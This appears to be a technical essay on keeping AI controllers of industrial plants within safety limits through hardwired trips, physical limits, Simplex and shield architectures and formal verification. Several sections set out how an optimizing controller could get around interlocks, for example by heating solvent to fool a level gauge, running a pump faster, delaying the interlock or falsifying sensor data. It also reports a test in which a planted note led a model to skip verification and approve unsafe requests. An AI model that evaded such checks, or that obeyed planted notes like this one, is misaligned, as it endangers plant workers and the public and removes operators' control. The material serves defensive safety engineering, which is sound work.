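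2^(36/4.7) ≈ 200

With a doubling time of eight months, the factor would be about 23. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and it has few long tasks for measuring the newest models. But even at the slower rate, a three-year-old rating would be a poor guide.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice after the Zero Energy result. Help Net Security reports that he told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also expected openly downloadable models to reach comparable skill during 2027. He cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

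An ordinary software patch does not usually raise this problem. Part 4-1 calls for suppliers to fix flaws promptly, and ordinary control software is still unable to attack the trip after a fix. An update to an AI controller may both correct a flaw and increase the model's skill. The owner could require a new assessment before each update, but if an assessment takes three months and updates come monthly, the plant will run either an old model or an unassessed one. The owner can avoid this by setting the conduit's target for the most capable attacker from the start, at a higher initial cost.

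### Motivation

The remaining column of the table is the hardest to fill in. Part 3-2 notes that people who estimate likelihood consider the motivation and capability of the threat source, the history of similar threats, known vulnerabilities and the attractiveness of the target. An AI controller in a chemical plant has no history to consult. In the tests of whether models break rules, the rate ranged from almost zero to above 80%, depending on the situation.

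"Motivation" also covers both how much someone wants the harm and how long they will keep trying, which usually go together in people. A model may have no interest in harm and still persist for the 42 hours that GPT-6 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy, because it continues until it succeeds or its budget runs out. Its motivation is low if judged by interest in harm, which suggests SL 2 at most, but high if judged by persistence, which suggests SL 4. Persistence is the better guide for the conduit, because the gateway has to withstand the number and quality of attempts, whatever the reason for them.

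Owners can influence an AI controller's persistence and incentive more than they can a human attacker's. They can limit the controller's computing time, withhold tools that it doesn't need to run the reactor, and set a production target that it can reach at 2.1 bar. These steps might justify SL 3 instead of SL 4 for the conduit, but not SL 2, because an intruder who takes over the controller can bring other tools and another objective.

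Raising the conduit from SL 3 to SL 4 would still let the controller command the feed valve. If the main worry is a fast runaway that gets filtered out as noise, the owner would do better to spend the money on correcting the trip's logic or physically limiting how far the valve can open.

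## Physical limits and hardwired trips

A steel stop that keeps the reactor's feed valve from opening past 40% works the same way whatever the controller commands. It has no software flaws to exploit and no setting to change over a network. But it limits the valve's position, not the flow. Flow through a fixed opening also depends on the pressure difference across it, and roughly doubles when that difference quadruples. A controller that also sets the feed pump's speed could therefore run the pump faster to recover some of the flow lost to the stop.

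Other physical protections also work whatever the controller commands, but only under certain physical conditions, so the owner has to know which of those conditions the controller can change.

### Removing the hazard

The most thorough physical protection is to have less hazardous material in the plant. AIChE (2012), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, traces this approach to "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", a 1977 lecture by Trevor Kletz of the British company ICI. Kletz suggested eliminating hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. The Flixborough disaster prompted his 1978 article of the same name, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*. Engineers now call the approach inherently safer design. The Chemical Engineer's *Words from the Wise* (2022) defines it a little more broadly, to include designs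 that reduce people's exposure to a hazard or the chance that it occurs.

Suppose the reactor holds 5,000 kg of reacting liquid, and a design with better mixing could make as much product with 50 kg. A rupture would then release 99% less at once, and no command from the controller could make the smaller vessel hold 5,000 kg. The controller would still influence how much more liquid flows in through the feed line. At a feed rate of 100 kg a minute, another 50 kg would escape every half minute until something stopped the feed.

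The smaller reactor also gives the trip less time to act. It produces the same heat in a hundredth of the mass, so if cooling fails, the temperature rises about 100 times as fast. A rise of 1 °C a minute becomes 100 °C a minute, or more than 3 °C in the two seconds that the feed valve may take to close. The redesign makes accidents much less severe but may not make them less frequent.

### A heater that cannot overheat the vessel

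A heated vessel shows more exactly what a physical limit can guarantee. The vessel loses 25 watts to its surroundings for every degree by which it is warmer than they are. The surroundings are at 20 °C, and the vessel must stay below 120 °C. If the heater runs at full power indefinitely, the temperature rises until the heat lost equals the heat supplied:

Final temperature = temperature of surroundings + heater power / heat loss per degree

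For a 2 kW heater, this gives 20 + 2,000/25 = 100 °C. However the controller switches the heater on and off, it cannot supply more heat than continuous full power, so a vessel that starts cold never passes 100 °C. Nothing has to detect a high temperature or respond to it, so the limit has no probability of failure on demand.

A 10 kW heater would heat the vessel to 20 + 10,000/25 = 420 °C, so the vessel needs an interlock that cuts the power before 120 °C. If warming the vessel and its contents by one degree takes 500 kJ, full power would bring them from 100 °C to 120 °C in about 21 minutes. Whether the vessel then overheats depends on whether the interlock is working, and the controller can choose when to drive the temperature to that point.

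However, the small heater needs 7.7 hours to warm the vessel from 20 to 80 °C, while the 10 kW heater needs 54 minutes. An owner who buys the larger heater saves almost seven hours per batch but must depend on an interlock.

### When the physical premises change

The 2 kW limit also has a weakness. Suppose deposits build up on the vessel wall and act as insulation, cutting the heat loss from 25 to 18 watts per degree. The same heater then reaches

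20 + 2,000/18 = 131 °C

The limit holds only while the heat loss stays above 20 watts per degree, so the original design could tolerate a reduction of up to 20%. Smaller changes can also combine to break the limit. The temperature reaches 111 °C if the heat loss falls to 22 watts per degree, and 110 °C in a clean vessel if the surroundings are at 30 °C. With both changes, it reaches 121 °C.

A controller that can change these conditions can again exceed the limit. It may be able to stop the ventilation fan that cools the vessel wall, or choose a mixture that leaves more deposits. It could also add an ingredient that reacts and gives off heat, since 500 watts from a reaction would use up the whole margin. This can happen even if the controller's objective doesn't favour high temperatures. A controller rewarded for saving electricity is rewarded for reducing heat loss too, and would weaken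 the protection while doing what the owner asked.

The owner can size the heater for the lowest plausible heat loss. If that is 15 watts per degree, the heater must stay below 1.5 kW. The owner can also put the fan on a separate circuit and watch for fouling with a thermometer outside the controller's reach. At a steady 1.5 kW, a clean vessel settles at 80 °C and the fouled one at 103 °C.

Another option is to limit the energy instead of the power. Raising the vessel by 100 degrees takes 50 MJ, or about 13.9 kWh, even if no heat escapes. A battery that holds 13 kWh therefore cannot take the vessel from 20 to 120 °C, however thick the deposits are. But this limit assumes that the vessel starts at 20 °C, that nobody recharges the battery during a batch, and that the vessel stays full. If the controller can drain half the liquid, the rest needs much less energy to overheat.

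### Relief valves and trips without a program

A relief valve lets gas or liquid out when the pressure gets too high. In the simplest type, a spring holds a disc over an opening, and the pressure in the vessel lifts the disc at a set point, say 3.0 bar. The controller cannot send the valve a signal to stay shut.

The controller can still influence how much gas the valve has to release. If the valve can pass 2 kg a second and a runaway reaction produces 3 kg a second, the pressure keeps rising with the valve fully open. Engineers size relief valves for the worst runaway they expect, but a controller that chooses the ingredients and the feed rate may produce a worse one. It may also choose conditions that leave deposits in the valve's inlet.

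A hardwired trip needs an electrical circuit but no program. On the reactor, a pressure switch can replace the transmitter and logic. At 2.6 bar its contacts open and break the circuit that holds the feed valve open, and a spring closes the valve. A cut wire or a power failure also closes the valve, because the circuit is "de-energize-to-trip", like the reactor's existing trip. Carrone compares such designs to the ratchet in a lift, which stops the lift from dropping if the cable breaks.

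The wiring determines whether the controller can override the trip. If its contact and the pressure switch are in series, current flows only when both are closed, so the controller can shut the feed valve but cannot keep it open once the switch has tripped. If an electrician connects them in parallel by mistake, either one alone can hold the valve open, so the controller can override the trip.

A pressure switch doesn't store earlier readings, so it cannot have a flaw like the faulty noise filter, and nobody can raise its limit over a network. But its contacts can weld together and the valve can stick, and neither fault is a loss of power. The switch also gives no continuous reading that would reveal a fault between tests. Failure rates and proof tests therefore matter as much as before, and so does any way the controller can wear out the valve.

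### One-way data links

A one-way data link, or data diode, carries information in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. If the light source is on the trip's side, the controller can receive the trip's pressure readings but has no hardware for sending anything back.

The gateway between the reactor's two zones, by contrast, depends on correct software to block everything except read requests. With a one-way link, the trip broadcasts its readings, say ten times a second, without receiving any requests. The controller cannot request a lost reading again, but the next one arrives a tenth of a second later, and the trip can act without the controller.

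A one-way link protects the trip from harmful commands only if it carries messages from the trip to the controller. A link in the other direction would keep the trip's data private but leave it open to those commands. Engineers also need to update the trip's program, and if they use a laptop that also connects to the controller's network, the laptop provides the return path that the link was supposed to remove. Like the gateway, a one-way link leaves open the path through the vessel itself.

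### What the Therac-25 lost with its hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 accidents show what can happen when software replaces hardware interlocks. The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with electron beams or X-rays. Hospitals had installed only eleven of the machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

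An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks to keep the machine within safe limits and independent circuits to monitor the beam. Its hardware could work without the computer, which only added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of these protections.

In two accidents at Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator corrected the treatment settings during the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets. One part of the program missed the correction, while another used the corrected settings to move the turntable, which positions equipment in the beam. The beam and the turntable no longer matched, and the software had no check for this.

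The last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, involved a different flaw. The program skipped a check of the turntable's position whenever a one-byte counter passed 255 and returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" at that moment. AECL's preliminary measurements suggested a dose of 8,000 to 10,000 rads, instead of the 86 prescribed. With the turntable in the wrong position, each press at a random point in the cycle would have a 1 in 256 chance of hitting the flaw. A controller that could press repeatedly would have a 95% chance of hitting it within 765 attempts.

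The Therac-20's software contained the same error that caused the Tyler accidents, but Leveson and Turner report that the machine's hardware interlocks mitigated the consequences. Because the error had injured no one on the Therac-20, nobody recognised it until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore poor evidence about its software. An AI controller that runs for years behind a hardwired trip may likewise look safer than it is. The owner should record every time the trip acts, and should not treat a lack of accidents as a reason to remove the trip.

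AECL's March 1983 safety analysis treated computer errors almost entirely as random hardware failures. It excluded remaining programming errors because testing had reduced them. It gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

After the second Yakima accident, AECL announced a hardware circuit that would stop the beam after one excessive pulse, along with a sensor and a hardware interlock for the turntable. An independent consultant had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any accident on a single cause, and criticise the company's software practices and its response to early reports. Still, several of the corrections restored protection that did not depend on the program. In *The Therac-25*, looking back after 30 years, Leveson observes that where companies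 still use hardware backups, software often controls them. An owner who wants a hardwired trip therefore has to check that the circuit works without software.

### AI agents at a scientific facility

Engineers are now applying similar rules to AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research centre at Argonne National Laboratory. They recommend treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". They don't count written instructions as a safety boundary, because the model may misread or misapply them.

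Limits on travel, speed, exposure and command rate should be enforced in the equipment's firmware or control layer wherever possible, so that commands outside those limits fail before they reach the hardware. The existing machine-protection systems should still be able to override the agent, and a human operator should be able to do so immediately.

Du and colleagues also recommend a dedicated gateway that lets agents read selected values but write only to those a task requires. Changing the agent's code cannot lift this restriction, although the gateway is still software and offers less certainty than a one-way link. Another recommendation is a lock that lets only one program command an instrument at a time. If the lock is in the agent's own software, a second program can ignore it, so it should be as close to the equipment as possible.

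These recommendations come from people who run such systems, not from tests of whether an agent could get around the limits. Firmware limits also depend on who can change the firmware. An agent with permission to install updates could alter a travel limit set in firmware, but could not move a steel end stop.

### A simulated plant with fixed interlocks

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) reports measurements, but only from a simulated plant, which turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen and then separates the products in a distillation column. Ordinary controllers run the plant, language-model agents respond to faults, and eleven interlocks can override both. The agents can change certain targets, start standby pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment, but they cannot change an interlock's limit or bypass its commands.

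The test covered 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without agents, 18 ended in a plant stop. The table gives the number of stops with agents for each way the system checked proposed actions before carrying them out.

| Model | No extra check | Review by a second AI call | Simulation of the result | Rule checks | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
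| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Fewer stops meant more production but not necessarily more safety, since a stop often means that an interlock worked. In one scenario, liquid leaked from a drum below the column's condenser. An agent without an extra check used only permitted commands, but it lowered the drum's target level, which drained the drum faster. The interlock still worked, stopping the plant about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes without an agent.

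The simulation also includes faults that an interlock cannot correct. If the hydrogen vent can open only to 20%, an order to open it fully has little effect. In four scenarios, the condenser's cooling fell to a fifth of normal, and a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. If the vessel lost the same share of its cooling, the 2 kW heater would be able to heat it to 420 °C, the temperature a clean vessel reaches with the 10 kW heater.

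The biggest simplification is that the interlocks read the true state of the simulated plant, whereas real interlocks depend on sensors. One of the simulated faults makes the controller's pressure reading 1.2 bar too low, but the interlock still acts at a true 4.0 bar. If the interlock's own sensor had the same error, it would not act until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar. Readings in real plants are never free of such errors, so the results probably overstate how dependable the interlocks would be.

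The agents also had an advantage because the simulated plant paused while they worked. Mistral 7B averaged 405 seconds per decision when it used the simulation check. In the fastest single-fault scenario, the plant stops about seven minutes after a pump fails, so one decision would use nearly all the available time. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. All four models were small, and none had a reason or a way to defeat the interlocks. The experiment therefore provides evidence about faults and mistakes but not about a controller that searches for gaps in the interlocks.

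### Actions with no energy to limit

Physical limits work best when causing harm takes a large amount of something engineers can measure, such as heat, mass or pressure. An AI system needs almost no energy to send a false instruction, delete a record or publish a password. Limits such as heater ratings and relief valves therefore can't block a harmful message while allowing a harmless one of the same length.

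The nearest equivalent to a small heater is a missing connection. A computer with no network hardware cannot send a message over a network, whatever program it runs. This protection lasts only while nobody adds a connection or carries data out on a memory stick. It also removes useful functions, just as the small heater makes every batch take longer.

A slow connection offers partial protection. At 9,600 bits a second, copying a terabyte takes about 26 years, which would make it impractical to steal a large AI model over that line, but sending a password takes a fraction of a second.

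Budgets can also set a limit. An AI system that can pay only from a prepaid account holding $300 cannot spend $3,000 unless someone tops up the account or grants credit. However, an action's harm may have little to do with its price. On AISI's Zero Energy range, a $300 cap would have stopped a typical successful attack by GPT-6 Astra ($429) but not one by the newer GPT-6.2 Astra ($168). A better controller does not similarly reduce the energy needed to heat a vessel.

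The last resort is to cut the power. A switch in the supply to a computer does not rely on the program to shut itself down, and it works as long as the program cannot operate the switch or run on another supply. On the reactor, loss of power closes the feed valve and brings the process towards a safe state, but switching off a computer cannot recall a message or restore a deleted record. If a system sends 1,000 messages a second and a person takes 30 seconds to reach the switch, 30,000 messages have already gone out. Copies of the program on other computers also keep running.

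## Guarantees that hold for every possible command

The 2 kW heater cannot heat its vessel to 120 °C whatever the controller commands, but it also heats slowly. A program can sometimes keep more powerful equipment within the same limit by checking each command and replacing any that could lead past it. Engineers can then prove that the limit holds for every command, whether the controller acts at random or searches for a way past it. The proof depends on assumptions about the sensors, the equipment and the list of harms, and an optimizer may still exploit any that are false.

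### A tank that the controller cannot overfill

Suppose a tank holds 1,000 litres of solvent and an AI controller operates its inflow valve. Fully open, the valve lets in at most 5 litres a second. An interlock measures the level and can close the valve, but up to four seconds pass between the level crossing a threshold and the flow stopping. The interlock therefore has to act as soon as

level + largest inflow × response time > capacity

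With these figures, it cuts the inflow above 1,000 − 5 × 4 = 980 litres.

The worst the controller can do is hold the valve fully open. The level then passes 980 litres and rises by at most another 20 before the flow stops. Every other sequence of commands lets in the same amount or less, so the tank never overflows.

Under a worst-case guarantee, the system stays within its limit from every permitted starting state and for every command the controller may send, provided the listed assumptions hold. The guarantee applies unchanged to an optimizer, because "every command" includes any command the optimizer might find through repeated trials.

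An average failure rate gives no such protection. If an engineer had set the threshold at 990 litres, the tank would overflow only when more than 10 litres arrived during the four seconds. A controller that usually fills the tank slowly might let in that much on one approach in 500, a failure probability of 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 range. A new controller rewarded for filling the tank quickly would hold the valve fully open, and the level would reach 1,010 litres on every approach. With the threshold at 980 litres, neither controller can cause an overflow.

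The guarantee reduces usable storage by 20 litres, or 2% of the tank. A valve that took 40 seconds to close would reduce it by 200 litres. The engineers still need PFDavg, because the proof covers commands but not a valve that sticks open.

### The Simplex architecture

The tank is an easy case because closing the valve is always safe. An aircraft heading for the ground has no such switch, and something has to fly it out of danger. The Simplex architecture provides a second controller for this purpose. It has three parts:

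- The advanced controller normally runs the system. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it.
- The fallback controller is simpler and performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from certain states.
- The decision module chooses which of the two controls the equipment, and engineers verify it too.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit at that moment. It is recoverable if the fallback, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable. For example, an aircraft diving steeply 100 metres above the ground has not yet crashed, but may no longer be able to pull up.

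In each control cycle, the following happens:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out every state the system could be in by the next cycle if it carried out the command.
3. If the fallback could recover from all of those states, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

If the system is in R, the set of recoverable states, it is guaranteed to still be in R after one cycle, for every command and every disturbance within the assumed range. The same guarantee applies to every later cycle, so a system that starts in R never leaves it.

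A common way to simplify the second and third steps is to shrink R by a margin and switch to the fallback whenever the system leaves the smaller set. The margin is the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the length of a cycle. Suppose the aircraft needs at most 300 metres of height to recover, can descend at up to 200 metres a second, and runs the check ten times a second. The margin is 200 × 0.1 = 20 metres, so the fallback has to take over at 320 metres. At 310 metres the aircraft can still recover, but by the next check it might be at 290, which may be too low.

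Fighter aircraft use a system like this, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. The overview also describes a disagreement about where verification effort should go. Some engineers want to verify the fallback and the decision logic thoroughly, so that regulators can accept an advanced controller they could not certify on its own. Others want a scheme that makes no assumptions about the fallback.

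*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. It replaces the advance proof that the fallback is safe with checks during operation, so the fallback can also be a neural network. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands. The guarantee depends on the checks correctly predicting where each command leads.

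### Shields for learning agents

A shield applies the same idea to an agent that learns by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues wanted the agent to obey a safety rule even while learning, when its commands may be close to random.

Their example is also a tank, which holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

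That last rule makes the problem harder than it was for the solvent tank, because an action that is harmless now may make a violation unavoidable three seconds later. Alshiekh and colleagues treat it as a game between the agent and its surroundings. The surroundings may do anything allowed by a simplified description of the tank, called the "abstraction". The agent loses if the system ever breaks the safety rule.

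A computer solves the game by elimination. It starts with every state that obeys the rule, then removes those from which the surroundings could cause a violation whatever the agent does. Removing these may leave other states without a safe action, so it repeats the step until there are none left to remove. The shield then permits only actions that lead to a remaining state however the surroundings behave.

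The result for the tank is easy to check by hand. The shield never lets the agent open the valve above 93 litres. If the valve opens at 93 and inflow is at its maximum, the level reaches 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres before the valve can close again. Opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since up to 3 litres could drain while the valve has to stay closed. The full game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

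The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. Either way, the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under the abstraction. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end.

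When a shield replaces an agent's action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from the replacement. Orseau and Armstrong address the same question for shutdowns. If the agent gets the ordinary reward for whatever the shield did instead, it has no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions. Penalizing it for each correction discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that they stop. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

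An agent that constantly sends commands that would overfill the tank places a constant demand on the shield and its valve. As with a controller that keeps triggering the reactor's trip, the tank will then overflow almost as often as that equipment fails.

### Where an optimizer can still gain

The proof for the solvent tank relies on five assumptions:

- The gauge shows the true level.
- The model of the tank allows for everything the real tank can do. Engineers call such a model an over-approximation. Here it means that the inflow never exceeds 5 litres a second and nothing else raises the level.
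- The controller has no other route to the valve or the tank.
- The interlock stops the flow within four seconds every time.
- Overflow is the only harm that matters.

With an ordinary controller, each of these assumptions may occasionally fail by chance. But if storing more than 1,000 litres raises an optimizer's score, the optimizer will favour plans that do so, even if it has no information about the assumptions. The proof implies that every such plan makes at least one of them false.

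Many gauges calculate the level from the pressure at the bottom of the tank, which depends on the weight of the liquid above. Suppose this one does, and the controller can also heat the solvent. If a rise of 30 °C expands the solvent by 3%, its weight stays the same, so the gauge still shows 980 litres when the solvent takes up 980 × 1.03 ≈ 1,009. The tank overflows even though its inflow valve is shut. Human operators might heat a full tank on one day in a hundred, but a controller optimizing for profit might do it every day if warm solvent earned more.

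The assumed inflow fails in a similar way. Five litres a second may be the most the valve passes at the usual pump speed. If the controller can raise the flow to 7 litres a second by running the pump faster, the level climbs to 980 + 7 × 4 = 1,008 litres. A controller rewarded for filling tanks quickly has a reason to speed up the pump even if it gains nothing from an overflow. The owner can use a more cautious model that assumes 10 litres a second. This makes the guarantee more dependable but lowers the threshold to 960 litres, which leaves another 2% of the tank unused.

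Other routes include a second filling line, the engineering workstation, and a neighbouring tank that drains into this one. *S3A* (2012) considers a Simplex system in which malware has infected the advanced controller. The system's decision module monitors the state of both the computer and the plant, so it may detect an intrusion before the plant reaches a dangerous state. Even a verified program can leave such a route open. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

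Timing failures are easy to overlook because no command looks wrong. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the fallback and the decision module run in every control cycle, and that a crash of the operating system they depend on can stop both. In the solvent tank, a two-second delay brings the level to 980 + 5 × 6 = 1,010 litres. A controller that shares a processor with the interlock and makes better plans by computing for longer may cause that delay just by planning. Some Simplex designs avoid this by running the fallback and the decision module on a separate chip.

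The hardest assumption to check is that the list of harms is complete. The interlock on the solvent tank has no lower limit, so a controller that cannot raise its output by overfilling the tank may run it dry instead and wreck the pump. Each limit the owner adds blocks one way of raising output, and the optimizer switches to the best one left. An experienced engineer can probably list the serious harms possible with a tank, but nobody can do the same for an assistant that advises millions of people.

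### A test in which the gate shares the agent's evidence

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested what happens when a safety check has no access to the true state of the system. The test used a simulated local power grid with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. Too much solar power raises the voltage, so the grid operator caps how much each installation may feed in. An AI agent or other program requests higher caps for some installations, and a gate approves or rejects the request. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere on the grid more than 5% above nominal.

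An ordinary gate simulates the request and approves it if the predicted voltages are acceptable. The simulation starts from an estimate of the grid's current state, which relies partly on data that the solar installations send through outside companies' systems. The agent uses the same estimate, so if the data are false, the gate will make the same error as the agent.

Xia kept the true state of the grid in a separate hidden simulation to identify mistaken approvals. The 1,654 test requests were deliberately close to the limit. In the main attack, an attacker falsified the solar data just enough to make the voltage look acceptable while evading the statistical tests for bad data. The largest change to any reported voltage was typically small, with a median of 0.53%.

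| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| With the limit tightened by 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| With the limit tightened by 1% | 22% | 100% |
| With independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Tightening the limit helps little because an attacker who knows the margin can choose a request that falls just inside it. The gate in the last row also reads up to four electricity meters over a channel the attacker does not control. It adds the predicted rise in voltage to each reading and approves the request only if every total is within the limit. It then carries out a quarter or half of the request and checks that the voltage responds as predicted.

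For each metered point, Xia proves a worst-case guarantee with some slack:

true voltage afterwards ≤ limit + meter error + error in the predicted rise

False solar data could affect the result even though the data do not appear in this formula, because the third term depended on them. To predict the rise, the gate added the requested increase to each installation's reported output, up to the installation's maximum. Suppose an installation with a maximum of 100 kW is producing 20 kW, and the requested increase is 60 kW. If the installation falsely reports an output of 95 kW, the gate predicts an increase of only 5 kW.

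Xia found this weakness by letting the attacker choose the best of 18 candidate attacks against each gate. On 143 new unsafe requests, the attack chosen for the improved gate got 87% approved. Xia then changed the prediction to start from the caps the operator had set, which the attacker cannot falsify. After this repair, 20% still got through, compared with 11% for an attack chosen against the ordinary gate. Even a search over 18 options nearly doubled the failure rate, though Xia acknowledges that the result holds only for that search.

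Honest mistakes can also defeat the independent meters. If the grid's records show an installation on the wrong one of the three electrical phases, its meter readings carry the same wrong label. With this error and no attacker, the improved gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the ordinary one.

Xia also put three Claude language models in the agent's place. They often compared the estimate with the meters without being told to, and caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests under attack, though Xia had expected them to fail as the ordinary gate did. But a note in the data stating that verification was unnecessary led one model to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and another model approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. When Xia applied the improved gate to the models' decisions, it let through none of the 261 unsafe requests made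 under attack, with or without the note.

In this study an outsider falsified the data, and the agents had nothing to gain from a high voltage. An AI controller that relays sensor readings to its own interlock would be better able than the outsider to falsify them. The owner should therefore trace the source of every number in the interlock's calculation, including those used only for prediction.

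### The case for proof against an adversary

Guaranteed-safe AI would extend such guarantees from tanks and power grids to AI systems in general. Its supporters consider proof most valuable when someone is trying to break the system. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is likely to be inadequate in that case, because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Testing also relies on the surroundings staying the same. After a self-driving car completes a million safe miles, human drivers may learn how such cars react and drive more aggressively around them.

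Tegmark and Omohundro make the strongest version of the claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They write that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or "do what is provably impossible". They want powerful AI systems to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and run only code with a valid one.

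Finding a proof is hard, but checking one is mechanical, and one existing checker is only about 300 lines long. An untrusted AI system could therefore write both the code and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker. Under the plan, people would have to understand only the checker and the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof of safety is enough. Because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof exists that it always obeys a safety rule, some sequence of events must break the rule, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. The argument is sound for the mathematical description of the computer, but an unproved system is not necessarily unsafe, since a proof may exist that is far too long for anyone to find. A proved system may also fail if the real machine differs from its description, as the solvent tank does when the liquid expands.

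They recognise the second problem. Their list of unsolved problems includes sensors with provably valid readings and hardware that provably detects every physically possible form of tampering. They mention a known attack in which someone hides an extra component in a chip during manufacture, and a rare instruction slowly charges it until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended design would not cover the added component. In Xia's study, an accurate physical model gave the ordinary gate little protection against false data, which suggests that much depends on the sensor problem.

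### Objections to the world model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that the real world rarely fits a formal description. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. He says engineers have known of these limits for decades, and is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

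The objection has less force for the solvent tank, because its proof needs only an upper bound on the inflow, not chemistry or an exact forecast. The reactor is harder, because a bound on its pressure requires a bound on how fast the reaction releases heat. If the engineers know that rate only to within a factor of ten, they may have to restrict the feed to a tenth of what would usually be safe. Dickson's point is strongest for a proof that a new drug will harm nobody, which would require a bound on what the drug does in every human body.

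Developers may have to learn the world model from data when nobody can write down the rules. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works on the safety of such learned models and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough. One problem it describes is that optimization can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a verifier predicts the reactor's peak pressure with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. A plan that would really reach 2.8 bar gets past the 2.6 bar limit only if the error is at least 0.2 bar in the wrong direction, which happens about 2.3% of the time. If the controller submits 100 such plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

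1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

The model is as accurate as before, but the optimizer has selected a plan for which the model's prediction is wrong. An over-approximation avoids this by bounding the largest error, but for a learned model that bound is much harder to establish than the typical error.

Errors can also build on each other. In a hypothetical example from Wang and colleagues, a robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle. Its model stops tracking the obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay leaves too little time to stop. They also warn about systems in which one network both predicts the future and chooses the action. Shared data and internal representations can make both fail together, much as the agent and the gate did in Xia's study. A world model that checks an AI controller should therefore come from a separate source.

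In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a 2024 talk giving his personal views, Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and values a mix of approaches in such a new field, but has seen many papers that substantially overclaim.

### The proponents' answers

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the charge that the world is too complex to model. One is that the world model should include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is actually safe with probability at least

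(1 − ε)ⁿ

This accounts for errors in the model, but it can weaken a guarantee quickly. For a tank with one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, the bound is about 92% after a day and nearly zero after a year. The true probability may be much higher, because most errors in the model are harmless. But ε also has to hold in every situation the controller creates, and an optimizer may spend its time in the situations where the model is least accurate.

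They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably. That may be true, but the verifier needs a different kind of model. To get past a limit, a controller has to predict only one route well, while the verifier has to bound the outcome of every route. Even if the AI system contains a good model, people may not be able to extract or check it.

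Their remaining answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and in a formal model those beliefs are at least written down. An owner who reads that the proof assumes an inflow of no more than 5 litres a second can ask who controls the pump, but would have no reason to ask this after reading a long record of successful tests. The argument is convincing, but it does not show that a proof is possible or that it is the best use of a limited budget.

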